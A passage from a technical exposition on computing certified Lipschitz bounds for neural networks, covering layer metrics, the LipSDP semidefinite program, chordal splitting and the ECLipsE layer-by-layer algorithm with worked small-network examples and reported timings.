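Pauli and colleagues chose $H = 0$ to reduce the number of unknowns. If every layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, a general supply rate has 20,100 free entries per layer (5,050 in each of the symmetric matrices $Q_k$ and $R_k$, and 10,000 in $S_k$), whereas a metric has 5,050.

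One might expect a looser bound in return, since all the cross terms $S_k$ are gone. In fact the bound is the same. Take any supply rates with $H \succeq 0$, and define $X_k$ by a running minimum over the earlier vectors in the chain:

$$z_k^\top X_k z_k = \min_{z_0, \dots, z_{k-1}} \Big( \gamma^2 \|z_0\|^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j(z_{j-1}, z_j) \Big) .$$

The minimum is finite because $H \succeq 0$, and minimising a quadratic form over some of its variables leaves a quadratic form in the others. Going from $k-1$ to $k$ adds one term to the sum, and therefore

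$$s_k(z_{k-1}, z_k) \le z_{k-1}^\top X_{k-1} z_{k-1} - z_k^\top X_k z_k$$

for all vectors. A layer that satisfies the original inequality thus satisfies the metric version too. At the end of the chain, $H \succeq 0$ gives $X_l \succeq I$, so replacing $X_l$ with $I$ keeps the proof valid with the same $\gamma$. In the example with weights 3 and 2, the running minimum turns the two sector conditions into the metrics 36, 4 and 1, and the chain reads $36(\Delta x)^2 \ge 4(\Delta h_1)^2 \ge (\Delta h_2)^2$.

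The full matrix $H$ is still useful when the form of the supply rates is fixed in advance, as in the training methods based on passivity indices covered in a later section. Pauli and colleagues note that, for fully connected networks, the metric conditions are equivalent to the single large LMI of LipSDP, which the next section derives.

The two ends of the chain need not be multiples of the identity. In *LipKernel*, Pauli and colleagues let the user prescribe any positive definite $X_0$ and $X_l$, and the same sum then proves

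$$\Delta f^\top X_l\, \Delta f \le \Delta x^\top X_0\, \Delta x .$$

This is useful when some inputs are expected to vary more than others. Suppose one sensor reading may be off by 0.1 and another by 1. If $X_0$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, the ellipse $\Delta x^\top X_0 \Delta x \le 1$ extends 0.1 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A network that meets the condition with this $X_0$ and $X_l = I$ moves its output by at most 1 for any disturbance inside the ellipse. Similarly, $X_l$ can give some output classes more weight than others.

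A metric contains all the information about the preceding layers that the rest of the proof requires. *Sequential Synthesis of Distributed Controllers for Cascade Interconnected Systems* (2019) calls such an object a "messenger matrix". The paper checks the passivity of a cascade from one end to the other, passing a messenger matrix from each subsystem to its neighbour, so that a subsystem can be added at the end without redoing the earlier checks.

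### Depth as time

In their 2024 paper on general architectures, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer derive the same chain by treating the layer index $k$ as time. The network is then a dynamical system with state $h_k$ at time $k$, and its law of motion changes at every step because each layer has its own weights. If two copies of this system start at $x$ and $x'$, the Lipschitz constant bounds the ratio of their distance at time $l$ to their distance at time 0.

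Dynamic programming answers questions of this type by working backwards from the final time. Let $V_k(h, h')$ be the squared output difference that results when the two copies are at $h$ and $h'$ after layer $k$. Writing $F_k$ for the map that layer $k$ computes,

$$V_l(h, h') = \|h' - h\|^2, \qquad V_{k-1}(h, h') = V_k\big(F_k(h), F_k(h')\big) .$$

After $l$ steps, $V_0(x, x') = \|\Delta f\|^2$, so $\gamma$ is a gain bound exactly when $V_0(x, x') \le \gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2$ for all $x$ and $x'$. The bound still holds with "$\ge$" in place of the second equality, which leaves some freedom in choosing the functions. This formulation is exact, because suitable value functions exist whenever $\gamma$ is at least the true Lipschitz constant. But for a layer with 100 neurons, $V_k$ is a function of 200 variables with no simple formula, and the hardness results from the first section rule out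 an efficient exact method unless P = NP.

The relaxation is to admit only quadratic functions of the difference,

$$V_k(h, h') = (h' - h)^\top X_k (h' - h) ,$$

which brings back the layer metrics. A quadratic function of the difference gives the same value wherever in the signal space the two copies happen to be, whereas the true $V_k$ usually depends on the location as well.

In practice, the layer LMI loses further precision because it checks $V_{k-1} \ge V_k$ using only the slope limits of the activation function. With a single hidden layer, this is the only loss, since the last layer is linear, which makes $V_{l-1}$ exactly quadratic with $X_{l-1} = W_l^\top W_l$, and the first metric $\gamma^2 I$ is already the desired bound. The earlier network $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$ has one hidden layer, so its gain bound was 2 instead of 1 entirely because of this loss. With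 two or more hidden layers, the restriction to quadratic functions can also loosen the bound.

A network with two hidden layers of two neurons separates the effects. Let the first hidden layer be the one from the small network, $h_1 = (\mathrm{relu}(x), \mathrm{relu}(x-1))$, and let the rest compute

$$f = \mathrm{relu}(h_{1,2}) + \mathrm{relu}(h_{1,1} - h_{1,2}) ,$$

where $h_{1,i}$ is the output of neuron $i$. Since $h_{1,2}$ is never negative, $f$ is the larger of the two neurons' outputs. This is simply $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, with Lipschitz constant 1. The weight matrices are

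$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Suppose first that one could check each layer's inequality exactly, with no help from slope limits. As a function of $h_1$, the output has gradient $(1, 0)$ in one region and $(0, 1)$ in another, so a valid metric must satisfy $v^\top X_1 v \ge v_1^2$ and $v^\top X_1 v \ge v_2^2$ for every vector $v$. The first layer, for its part, turns $\Delta x$ into $(1, 0)\Delta x$ when $x$ is between 0 and 1, and into $(1, 1)\Delta x$ when $x$ is above 1. Let $q(v) = v^\top X_1 v$. Then $\gamma^2$ must be at least $q(1,0)$ and at least $q(1,1)$, and

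$$\tfrac13\, q(1,0) + \tfrac23\, q(1,1) = \tfrac29\, q(2,1) + \tfrac19\, q(1,2) \ge \tfrac29 \cdot 4 + \tfrac19 \cdot 4 = \tfrac43 .$$

Therefore, no quadratic metric gives a gain bound below $\sqrt{4/3} \approx 1.155$. The matrix with $4/3$ on the diagonal and $-2/3$ elsewhere attains this value.

Checking the layers with slope limits, as one has to in practice, raises the bound a little more. The best metrics are

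$$X_0 = \frac{27}{16}, \qquad X_1 = \frac34 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_3 = 1 ,$$

with multipliers $\Lambda_1 = \tfrac98 I$ and $\Lambda_2 = \tfrac32 I$. For the first layer, subtracting the activation constraint from $X_0(\Delta x)^2 - \Delta h_1^\top X_1 \Delta h_1$ leaves a perfect square, $\tfrac34(\Delta h_{1,1} + \Delta h_{1,2} - \tfrac32\Delta x)^2$, which confirms the inequality. The gain bound is $\sqrt{27/16} \approx 1.299$.

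| Allowed in the proof | Best gain bound |
|---|---|
| Any value functions | 1 |
| Quadratic metrics, layers checked exactly | 1.155 |
| Quadratic metrics, layers checked with slope limits | 1.299 |
| One number per layer (product bound) | 3.236 |

### Why scalar gains lead back to the product bound

The last row of the table comes from restricting every metric to a multiple of the identity, $X_k = c_k I$ with $c_k > 0$. Then $c_0 = \gamma^2$ and $c_l = 1$, and the chain compares only the lengths of the increments. By the Schur complement, the layer LMI for a relu layer becomes

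$$c_{k-1} I \;\succeq\; W_k^\top \Lambda_k (2\Lambda_k - c_k I)^{-1} \Lambda_k W_k .$$

The matrix between $W_k^\top$ and $W_k$ is diagonal, with entries $\lambda^2/(2\lambda - c_k)$, one for each neuron's weight $\lambda$. Because $\lambda^2 - c_k(2\lambda - c_k) = (\lambda - c_k)^2 \ge 0$, every entry is at least $c_k$, and it equals $c_k$ when $\lambda = c_k$. The best multiplier is therefore $\Lambda_k = c_k I$, and what remains is $c_{k-1} I \succeq c_k W_k^\top W_k$, or

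$$c_{k-1} \ge c_k \|W_k\|^2 .$$

The last layer gives the same condition directly. Chaining the conditions from the output back to the input yields

$$\gamma^2 = c_0 \ge \|W_1\|^2 \|W_2\|^2 \cdots \|W_l\|^2 ,$$

and equality is possible. The smallest gain bound is exactly the product bound. Separate weights for the neurons do not help here, although they were worth a factor of about 5 in the earlier two-neuron example. They only pay off if the metrics can also distinguish between neurons.

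In the small network $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, the last layer requires $c_1 \ge 2$, and the first layer then requires $c_0 \ge 4$. This gives a bound of $\gamma = 2$, whereas the full metric from the previous section proves a bound of 1.

The loss can compound with depth. Suppose a network's weight matrices alternate between $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 10)$, with relu in between and no biases. The second layer in each pair undoes the scaling of the first, so with ten weight matrices the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But every matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is $10^{10}$. Alternating the metric between $I$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.01, 100)$ gives the exact constant. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, call the product of weight norms "rather conservative".

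Diagonal metrics would have been enough in that example, which involves only differences of scale, but they cannot represent a relation between neurons. For the small network, a metric $X_1 = \mathrm{diag}(p, q)$ satisfies $X_1 \succeq W_2^\top W_2$ only if $pq \ge p + q$, which forces $p + q \ge 4$. For $x > 1$ both neurons move together with $x$, so $\gamma^2$ must be at least $p + q$, and the bound is again 2. This limitation affects networks with maximum pooling, because the constraint that Pauli and colleagues derived for such a layer in 2022 requires a diagonal metric. They point out that the information about the worst-case direction is lost there.

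Scalar gains are also restrictive when the bound is imposed during training. Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, argue that if the layers' gains must multiply to at most $\gamma$, the network's true Lipschitz constant often ends up well below $\gamma$, making the network less expressive than the bound allows. In their own networks, each layer has an internal state that it updates at every time step and an activation function at its output. The telescoping argument still applies, with each supply rate summed over time and every state starting at zero. Each layer inherits the previous layer's output metric and scales its input weights to match, so one layer can amplify a direction strongly as long as later layers do not pass it on.

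## The semidefinite program that yields the global gain bound

LipSDP predates the layerwise conditions and does not use layer metrics. Fazlyab and colleagues summed the weighted activation constraints of all hidden layers and compared the total with the gain inequality in one large matrix condition. For fully connected networks, this condition gives the same bound as the chain of layer metrics, and splitting the large matrix into smaller pieces reintroduces the metrics.

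### One hidden layer

Take $f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, with activation slopes between 0 and 1. Since $\Delta f = W_2 \Delta h_1$, a gain bound for $f$ amounts to a supply rate for the hidden layer, with $R = \gamma^2 I$, $S = 0$ and $Q = -W_2^\top W_2$. With these matrices, the layer LMI derived earlier becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} \gamma^2 I & -W_1^\top \Lambda \\ -\Lambda W_1 & 2\Lambda - W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

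The unknowns are $\gamma^2$ and the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$, one per hidden neuron. All of them enter linearly, so minimising $\gamma^2$ is a semidefinite program. (Minimising $\gamma$ itself would give the same answer, but $\gamma$ does not enter linearly.)

The bottom-right block requires $2\Lambda \succeq W_2^\top W_2$, so each $\lambda_i$ must be at least half the squared length of neuron $i$'s column in $W_2$. But large multipliers enlarge the off-diagonal blocks, which requires a larger $\gamma^2$.

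As in the layer LMI, general slope limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add $2\alpha\beta\, W_1^\top \Lambda W_1$ to the top-left block and multiply the off-diagonal blocks by $\alpha+\beta$. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) generalises the certificate further by using a separate slope interval for each neuron.

### The small network by hand

For $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, the weights are $W_1 = (1,1)^\top$ and $W_2 = (1,-1)$. With multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the condition is

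$$\begin{pmatrix} \gamma^2 & -\lambda_1 & -\lambda_2 \\ -\lambda_1 & 2\lambda_1 - 1 & 1 \\ -\lambda_2 & 1 & 2\lambda_2 - 1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The bottom-right block is positive definite when $1/\lambda_1 + 1/\lambda_2 < 2$. The Schur complement then simplifies to

$$\gamma^2 \ge \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{2} .$$

So the multipliers should be small on average, while their reciprocals must not average more than 1. The best compromise is $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, which suggests $\gamma = 1$. At that point the block is only semidefinite and the Schur complement formula no longer applies, but one can check the full matrix directly:

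$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Its quadratic form is $(\Delta x - \Delta h_{1,1} - \Delta h_{1,2})^2$, which is never negative. This proves a gain bound of 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant. The product bound is 2.

The improvement comes from cancellation between the two neurons. The entries equal to $+1$ in the bottom-right block come from $-W_2^\top W_2$, and they are positive because the output weights have opposite signs. Changing the second output weight to $+1$ gives $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$. This leaves the spectral norms and the product bound unchanged, but the two entries become $-1$. The smallest feasible $\gamma$ is then 2, with both multipliers equal to 2, which is also correct because this network has slope 2 for $x > 1$.

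If we replace relu with leaky relu of slopes $a$ and 1, the multipliers $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ still work. The quadratic form becomes $((1+a)\Delta x - \Delta h_{1,1} - \Delta h_{1,2})^2$ and the gain bound is $1 - a$. For $a = 0.1$ the bound is 0.9, which is again the exact constant.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, construct wider networks of the same kind, whose output weights alternate in sign. For $m$ copies of the pair above, the product bound is $2m$ and the LipSDP bound is $m$. The LipSDP bound is exact when the biases in each pair are 0 and $-1$. If the biases are equal, every pair cancels, as in the earlier network $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$, and the true constant is 0. LipSDP still gives $m$, so its overestimate grows with the width.

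### Many hidden layers

A network with $l$ weight matrices has a multiplier $\Lambda_k$ for each of its $l-1$ hidden layers. For slopes between 0 and 1, LipSDP is the problem of minimising $\gamma^2$ subject to

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}
\gamma^2 I & -W_1^\top \Lambda_1 & & \\
-\Lambda_1 W_1 & 2\Lambda_1 & \ddots & \\
 & \ddots & \ddots & -W_{l-1}^\top \Lambda_{l-1} \\
 & & -\Lambda_{l-1} W_{l-1} & 2\Lambda_{l-1} - W_l^\top W_l
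\end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 ,$$

where every $\Lambda_k$ is diagonal with nonnegative entries. The matrix is block-tridiagonal, since each activation constraint involves only two neighbouring layers. It has one row for each network input and each hidden neuron. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons therefore has a matrix with 984 rows, but only 201 unknowns.

Feasibility proves the bound in the same way as for the coupling matrix $H$. With the increments $\Delta x, \Delta h_1, \dots, \Delta h_{l-1}$ stacked into one vector $\Delta h$,

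$$\Delta h^\top M\, \Delta h = \gamma^2 \|\Delta x\|^2 - \sum_{k=1}^{l-1} 2\,\Delta h_k^\top \Lambda_k (W_k \Delta h_{k-1} - \Delta h_k) - \|\Delta f\|^2 .$$

If $M \succeq 0$, the left-hand side is nonnegative, and the activation constraints make every term of the sum nonnegative, so $\gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta f\|^2 \ge 0$.

The original theorem also allowed multipliers that couple any two hidden neurons, even in different layers, but that part depends on the false lemma. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) therefore restates the theorem with diagonal multipliers.

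Any feasible choice of multipliers proves its own $\gamma$, whether or not it is optimal. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use this to place the product bound inside LipSDP. In the scaling used here, their choice is

$$\Lambda_k = \|W_{k+1}\|^2 \cdots \|W_l\|^2\, I ,$$

which makes $M$ positive semidefinite when $\gamma$ is the product of all the spectral norms. The optimum of LipSDP is therefore never worse than the product bound. Other formulas for feasible multipliers lead to faster methods, which the next section covers.

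### Splitting the matrix into layers

The layerwise conditions from the previous section use a smaller matrix for each hidden layer:

$$Z_k = \begin{pmatrix} X_{k-1} & -W_k^\top \Lambda_k \\ -\Lambda_k W_k & 2\Lambda_k - X_k \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad X_0 = \gamma^2 I, \qquad X_{l-1} = W_l^\top W_l .$$

One direction of the equivalence is that if every $Z_k$ is positive semidefinite, so is $M$. To show this, we pad each $Z_k$ with zeros to the size of $M$, placing its entries in the rows and columns that belong to $h_{k-1}$ and $h_k$, and add the results. In the block for $h_k$, $Z_k$ contributes $2\Lambda_k - X_k$ and $Z_{k+1}$ contributes $X_k$, so the metric $X_k$ cancels and the sum is $M$. Since a sum of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite, so is $M$.

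Conversely, suitable metrics always exist if $M \succeq 0$. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, using a theorem about sparse matrices. The sparsity pattern of $M$ can be drawn as a graph with one vertex per row and an edge between two vertices wherever the corresponding entry may be nonzero. Each neuron is then joined to all neurons in its own layer and in the layers next to it. The maximal cliques, which are groups of mutually joined vertices that cannot be enlarged, are therefore the pairs of neighbouring layers. The graph is also chordal, which means that every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle.

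The theorem states that a matrix with a chordal pattern is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each confined to one maximal clique. In $M$, only the piece for the pair $(h_{k-1}, h_k)$ covers the block $-\Lambda_k W_k$, so that piece must contain the whole block. The diagonal block $2\Lambda_k$ lies in two pieces, and the only choice is how to divide it between them. If $X_k$ denotes the share that goes to the next pair, the pieces are the matrices $Z_k$, so the layer metrics $X_k$ are the variables that determine how $M$ is split.

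When $M$ is positive definite, eliminating one layer at a time gives the metrics explicitly. Taking the Schur complement with respect to the first block removes $\Delta x$ and changes the next diagonal block from $2\Lambda_1$ to $X_1$. Continuing in the same way gives

$$X_k = 2\Lambda_k - \Lambda_k W_k X_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top \Lambda_k ,$$

and at the last hidden layer what remains is the requirement that this $X_{l-1}$ satisfy $X_{l-1} \succeq W_l^\top W_l$. Kuang and colleagues derive the same recursion and identify it as a block Cholesky factorisation of the LipSDP matrix. It also agrees with the running minimum that turned general supply rates into metrics.

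The two-hidden-layer network from the previous section, which computes $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ in a roundabout way, shows the split in numbers. With $\gamma^2 = 27/16$, $\Lambda_1 = \tfrac98 I$ and $\Lambda_2 = \tfrac32 I$, the large matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}
\tfrac{27}{16} & -\tfrac98 & -\tfrac98 & 0 & 0 \\
-\tfrac98 & \tfrac94 & 0 & 0 & -\tfrac32 \\
-\tfrac98 & 0 & \tfrac94 & -\tfrac32 & \tfrac32 \\
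0 & 0 & -\tfrac32 & 2 & -1 \\
0 & -\tfrac32 & \tfrac32 & -1 & 2
\end{pmatrix} .$$

The first hidden layer occupies rows 2 and 3, and its diagonal block divides as

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac94 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac94 \end{pmatrix} = \frac34 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac34 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The first term combines with the row for $x$ to form the perfect square from the previous section. The second term, the metric $X_1$ from the same section, combines with the rows for the second hidden layer. Eliminating the first hidden layer from this second piece leaves zero, so the piece is also positive semidefinite. Splitting the block evenly, with $\tfrac98 I$ on each side, would fail because the first piece would then require $\gamma^2 \ge 9/4$.

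The pieces are small, but a solver has to solve them together because each metric appears in two of them. ul Abdeen and colleagues propose a split into fully independent problems, one per weight matrix, whose solutions are the squared spectral norms. They state that the resulting product equals the LipSDP bound if each activation function is 1-Lipschitz. The small network is a counterexample, since LipSDP gives 1 and the product is 2. Solving independent problems still gives a valid bound, but only the product bound.

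Splitting the matrix this way changes the running time and leaves the bound as it was. Xue and colleagues compared the two forms on 50 random networks with 2 inputs, between 10 and 50 neurons per layer, and between 5 and 50 weight matrices. For the largest of these networks, $M$ has 2,452 rows, while no $Z_k$ has more than 100. In exchange, the solver must find 48 metrics with 1,275 free entries each. The split form was much faster for networks with more than about 20 layers, but not necessarily for those with 10 or fewer, where setting up the extra constraints costs more than it saves. It also used more memory. The product bound took less than 0.1 seconds on every network. (The experiments included coupled multipliers too. The lower values these gave are not valid bounds, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge in a later footnote.)

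### One weight per neuron or one per layer

Fazlyab and colleagues called the version with a separate multiplier for each neuron LipSDP-Neuron. In LipSDP-Layer, all neurons of a layer share one multiplier, so $\Lambda_k = \lambda_k I$. This restriction is milder than the one in the previous section, where requiring each metric to be a multiple of the identity led back to the product bound. LipSDP-Layer leaves the metrics free, so its bound can still account for cancellation between neurons.

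| Network | Lipschitz constant | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$ | 1 | 2 | 2.08 | 3.16 |
| $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ with two hidden layers | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 3.24 |
| $\mathrm{relu}(10x_1)/10$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 10 |

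The last row is the earlier example in which a shared multiplier gives a poor bound. Multiplying a relu neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $d$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $d$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Kuang and colleagues point out that this rescaling can change the LipSDP-Layer bound but not the LipSDP-Neuron bound. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the factors $d$. For the rescaled network, replacing $\Lambda$ with $D^{-1}\Lambda D^{-1}$ multiplies the original LipSDP matrix on both sides by a diagonal matrix with positive entries, which preserves whether it is positive semidefinite. LipSDP-Layer cannot make this replacement when the factors differ, because the new multiplier then has unequal entries even if the old one was a multiple of the identity. If the factor 10 in the last row is replaced by a large number $t$, the LipSDP-Layer bound grows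 like $t/2$, while the true constant stays at 1.

This suggests an intermediate method, which is to rescale the neurons to minimize the product bound. LipSDP-Neuron never gives a worse bound than this method, because rescaling does not change the LipSDP-Neuron bound, which never exceeds the product bound. The minimized product bound is the one LipSDP-Neuron would give if the activation constraint allowed all slopes in $[-1, 1]$. Any further improvement from LipSDP must therefore come from using the fact that relu never decreases.

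Kuang and colleagues measured both effects on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The product bound was 26.78. Optimising the rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, Xu and Sivaranjani's layer-by-layer approximation of LipSDP, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling therefore achieved a little over half of the improvement in about a tenth of the computing time. They report that the remaining gap almost disappears for networks trained in other ways, such as with an adaptive optimiser. Much of what LipSDP achieves on shallow trained networks may be a correction for badly scaled neurons, although one detailed example is weak evidence.

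### The 2019 experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues ran their tests on a 9-core processor with 16 GB of memory. They first timed the two variants on networks with one hidden layer:

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron (s) | LipSDP-Layer (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.22 | 2.85 |
| 1,000 | 27.91 | 17.88 |
| 2,000 | 200.88 | 146.09 |
| 3,000 | 734.63 | 473.25 |

LipSDP-Neuron took about 140 times as long with six times as many neurons. LipSDP-Layer has only two unknowns here, compared with 3,001 for LipSDP-Neuron on the largest network, but it took only about a third less time. Most of the computing time comes from the size of the matrix, which is the same for both.

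For deep networks, "Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks" cuts the network into pieces with five hidden layers each, bounds the gain of each piece separately and multiplies the bounds. For a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, or 50,000 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 707.56 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 216.49 seconds. Different processors can work on the pieces in parallel. Unlike the chordal split, however, this split loses accuracy, because multiplying the gains of two pieces restricts the metric at the cut to a multiple of the identity.

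To test how tight LipSDP's bounds are, Fazlyab and colleagues trained classifiers with five hidden layers to more than 97% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits and compared LipSDP with two earlier methods. CPLip, by Combettes and Pesquet, treats each activation function as an average of the identity and another function that never enlarges the difference between two inputs. (Relu, for example, is the average of $x$ and $|x|$.) Its running time grows exponentially with the number of layers. SeqLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, searches for the worst activation slopes between each pair of neighbouring weight matrices. In practice the search is greedy and can miss the worst case, so its result may lie below the true Lipschitz constant. LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller values than both methods, and its values are proven upper bounds, unlike SeqLip's.

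Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that the true Lipschitz constants of these classifiers were very close to $\|W_l \cdots W_1\|$, which they treated as a lower bound, but this quantity can exceed the true constant. For instance, $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$ equals $x$ and has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. $\|W_l \cdots W_1\|$ is instead a lower bound on the value LipSDP can give. The identity function has slope 1 everywhere, so it satisfies relu's slope limits, and any LipSDP bound must also hold for the linear network obtained by replacing each relu with the identity. That network's Lipschitz constant is $\|W_l \cdots W_1\|$. A LipSDP value close to $\|W_l \cdots W_1\|$ therefore shows that the slope limits alone could not prove a much smaller bound, though the true constant may still be well below it.

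In further experiments, two methods for making classifiers robust, training on deliberately perturbed images and minimising a provable bound on the worst-case loss, produced networks with lower Lipschitz bounds than ordinary training did. As Fazlyab and colleagues demanded more robustness, accuracy eventually fell, and the Lipschitz bounds fell with it. They also found larger bounds for leaky relu networks than for relu networks of the same shape and accuracy. The activation function alone does not explain this, because switching the small network to leaky relu without changing its weights lowers the constant.

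They used the bounds to certify individual test images against perturbations that change every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. With 784 pixels, such a perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to $\sqrt{784}\,\varepsilon = 28\varepsilon$. The certified change per pixel is therefore 1/28 of the certified Euclidean radius. This conversion is valid but crude, because it assumes that the network is equally sensitive in every direction.

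## Layer-by-layer algorithms for deep networks

LipSDP becomes impractical at a few thousand neurons. General SDP solvers use interior-point methods, which take few steps but need a lot of computation for each one. For a constraint matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ unknowns, Xu and Sivaranjani give the computational complexity as order $A^3 + A^2B^2$. A network with $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons has roughly $nm$ rows and $nm$ unknowns, so LipSDP's complexity grows like $n^4m^4$. Doubling either the depth or the width multiplies it by 16. Memory is also a problem, because each step solves a dense system of equations with one row and one column per unknown. That system takes up about 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 neurons and 80 gigabytes for 100,000.

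Each remedy described so far has a drawback. Sharing one multiplier among all neurons of a layer can cut the running time by more than half, but it loosens the bound and leaves the matrix as large as before. Cutting the network into pieces, as Fazlyab and colleagues did, loosens the bound at every cut. The chordal split of Xue and colleagues keeps the bound, but its pieces share unknowns, so the solver must still handle them all at once. Newer methods either fix the multipliers one layer at a time, which gives up the best possible bound, or keep the full problem but replace the solver, which gives up the dependable convergence of interior-point methods.

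### An exact recursion

Eliminating one layer at a time from the LipSDP matrix produced a recursion for the layer metrics in the previous section. It started from $X_0 = \gamma^2 I$, which is awkward when $\gamma$ is the unknown. Dividing every metric and every multiplier by $\gamma^2$ removes the difficulty. In these rescaled quantities,

$$X_0 = I, \qquad F_k = W_k X_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top, \qquad X_k = 2\Lambda_k - \Lambda_k F_k \Lambda_k ,$$

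and $\gamma$ appears only at the end. For given multipliers that keep every $X_k$ positive definite, the smallest gain bound they prove is

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\big(W_l X_{l-1}^{-1} W_l^\top\big)} ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Xu and Sivaranjani derived this form in 2024 (with multipliers twice as large as the ones here). No matrix in it is larger than a single layer, and the best choice of multipliers still gives the LipSDP bound.

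The matrices $F_k$ have a useful meaning. If the network stopped at the pre-activation of layer $k$, its squared gain bound would be $\lambda_{\max}(F_k)$.

### ECLipsE

The recursion does not specify how to choose the multipliers. Xu and Sivaranjani's algorithm ECLipsE goes from the input to the output and chooses each $\Lambda_k$ to minimise $\lambda_{\max}(F_{k+1})$. This minimises the gain bound up to the next pre-activation, with all earlier multipliers fixed.

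This is a small SDP. The condition $\lambda_{\max}(F_{k+1}) \le 1/c$ is equivalent to $X_k \succeq c\,W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$, so the task is to find the largest $c$. Since $X_k$ is quadratic in $\Lambda_k$, a Schur complement is needed to make the condition linear:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2\Lambda_k - c\,W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1} & \Lambda_k W_k \\ W_k^\top \Lambda_k & X_{k-1} \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The complete algorithm is short:

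1. Set $X_0 = I$.
2. For each hidden layer in turn, solve the small SDP for $\Lambda_k$ and compute $X_k$.
3. After the last hidden layer, compute $\gamma$ from the eigenvalue formula.

The cost is of order $nm^4$, so it grows only linearly with depth. Doubling the width still multiplies it by 16.

### What greedy choices lose

For a network with one hidden layer, ECLipsE gives the LipSDP bound, because its only small SDP minimises the final $\gamma$. With more hidden layers, it may not give that bound. The SDP for layer $k$ uses $W_{k+1}$ but none of the later weights, and it reduces the matrix $F_{k+1}$ to its largest eigenvalue, while the later layers may depend on other directions of $F_{k+1}$.

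The earlier network that computes $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ with two hidden layers shows the effect. ECLipsE's first SDP has the solution $\Lambda_1 = \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 1)$, while the LipSDP optimum, after rescaling, has $\Lambda_1 = \tfrac23 I$. They lead to

$$F_2 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac32 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac32 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_2 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac32 & -\tfrac34 \\ -\tfrac34 & \tfrac32 \end{pmatrix} .$$

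The largest eigenvalue is 2 for ECLipsE and $9/4$ for LipSDP, so ECLipsE has the better value at this point. But $W_3$ just sums the outputs of the two neurons, so the direction that matters is $(1,1)$, where the eigenvalue is 1 for ECLipsE and $3/4$ for LipSDP. Even with the best second multiplier, ECLipsE gives a final bound of $\gamma = \sqrt2 \approx 1.414$, compared with 1.299 for LipSDP.

Xu and Sivaranjani call this loss minor, and it was in their tests on random relu networks with four inputs, one output, 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 neurons per layer. Wherever LipSDP finished within 15 minutes, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% larger. But random weights have little of the structure that causes the problem in the example above, and the trained networks in the paper have only three layers, so the loss could be larger on deep trained networks.

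### ECLipsE-Fast

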